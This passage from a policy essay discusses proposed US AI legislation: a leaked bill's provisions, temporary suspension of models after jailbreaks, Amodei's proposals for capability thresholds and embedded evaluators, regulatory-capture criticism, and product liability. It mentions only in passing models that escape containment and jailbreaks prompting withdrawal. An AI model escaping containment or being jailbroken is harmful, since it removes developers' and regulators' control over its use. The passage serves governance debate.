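After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved. Hashim describes the bill as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted, and he praises the bill's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic told Politico, the source for TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, that the draft contained "sensible policies". After the backlash, the company promised to rewrite the provision overriding state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

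A temporary order might let the government respond quickly to a sudden jailbreak without letting officials keep a model offline indefinitely because of a single report. The government could suspend a model immediately on reasonable suspicion, but the suspension would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless officials showed a court their evidence. The developer would have to cooperate with testing in the meantime.

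### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further than the leaked bill. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and measures to slow the most advanced development. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

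Some of the proposals address criticisms of the bill. Ortutay reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests, so evaluators could no longer certify themselves. Amodei also suggests blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would apply even if no catastrophe were imminent. Johnson adds that a federal centre could get the power to decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei prefers this approach to limiting computing power because it would reward companies for building better safeguards.

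A rule based on capability thresholds would apply only when a developer built a stronger model, but an existing model can become unsafe because attackers have improved. So the law would also need to make developers renew their safety claims for models already on sale.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by supporting tests that only large companies can afford. Sacks had told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

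Some people who want more regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge is worth taking seriously, but the evidence for it is mixed. Mandatory testing would probably burden a small developer more than a large one, but blocking models above a capability threshold would affect leading companies first, including Anthropic. The leaked bill raises the opposite worry, that a company might use its influence to get rules too weak to restrain it. In either case, it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the evaluators. The bill would let developers pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

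*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Companies would be free to release a model but could have to pay for the harm it caused. This could encourage withdrawals, since a developer that kept selling a model after learning of a serious jailbreak would risk a lawsuit. A published minimum such as FAR.AI's could also help a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

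Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points. He thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Victims would also have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, which could be very hard if the developer had already deleted its logs.
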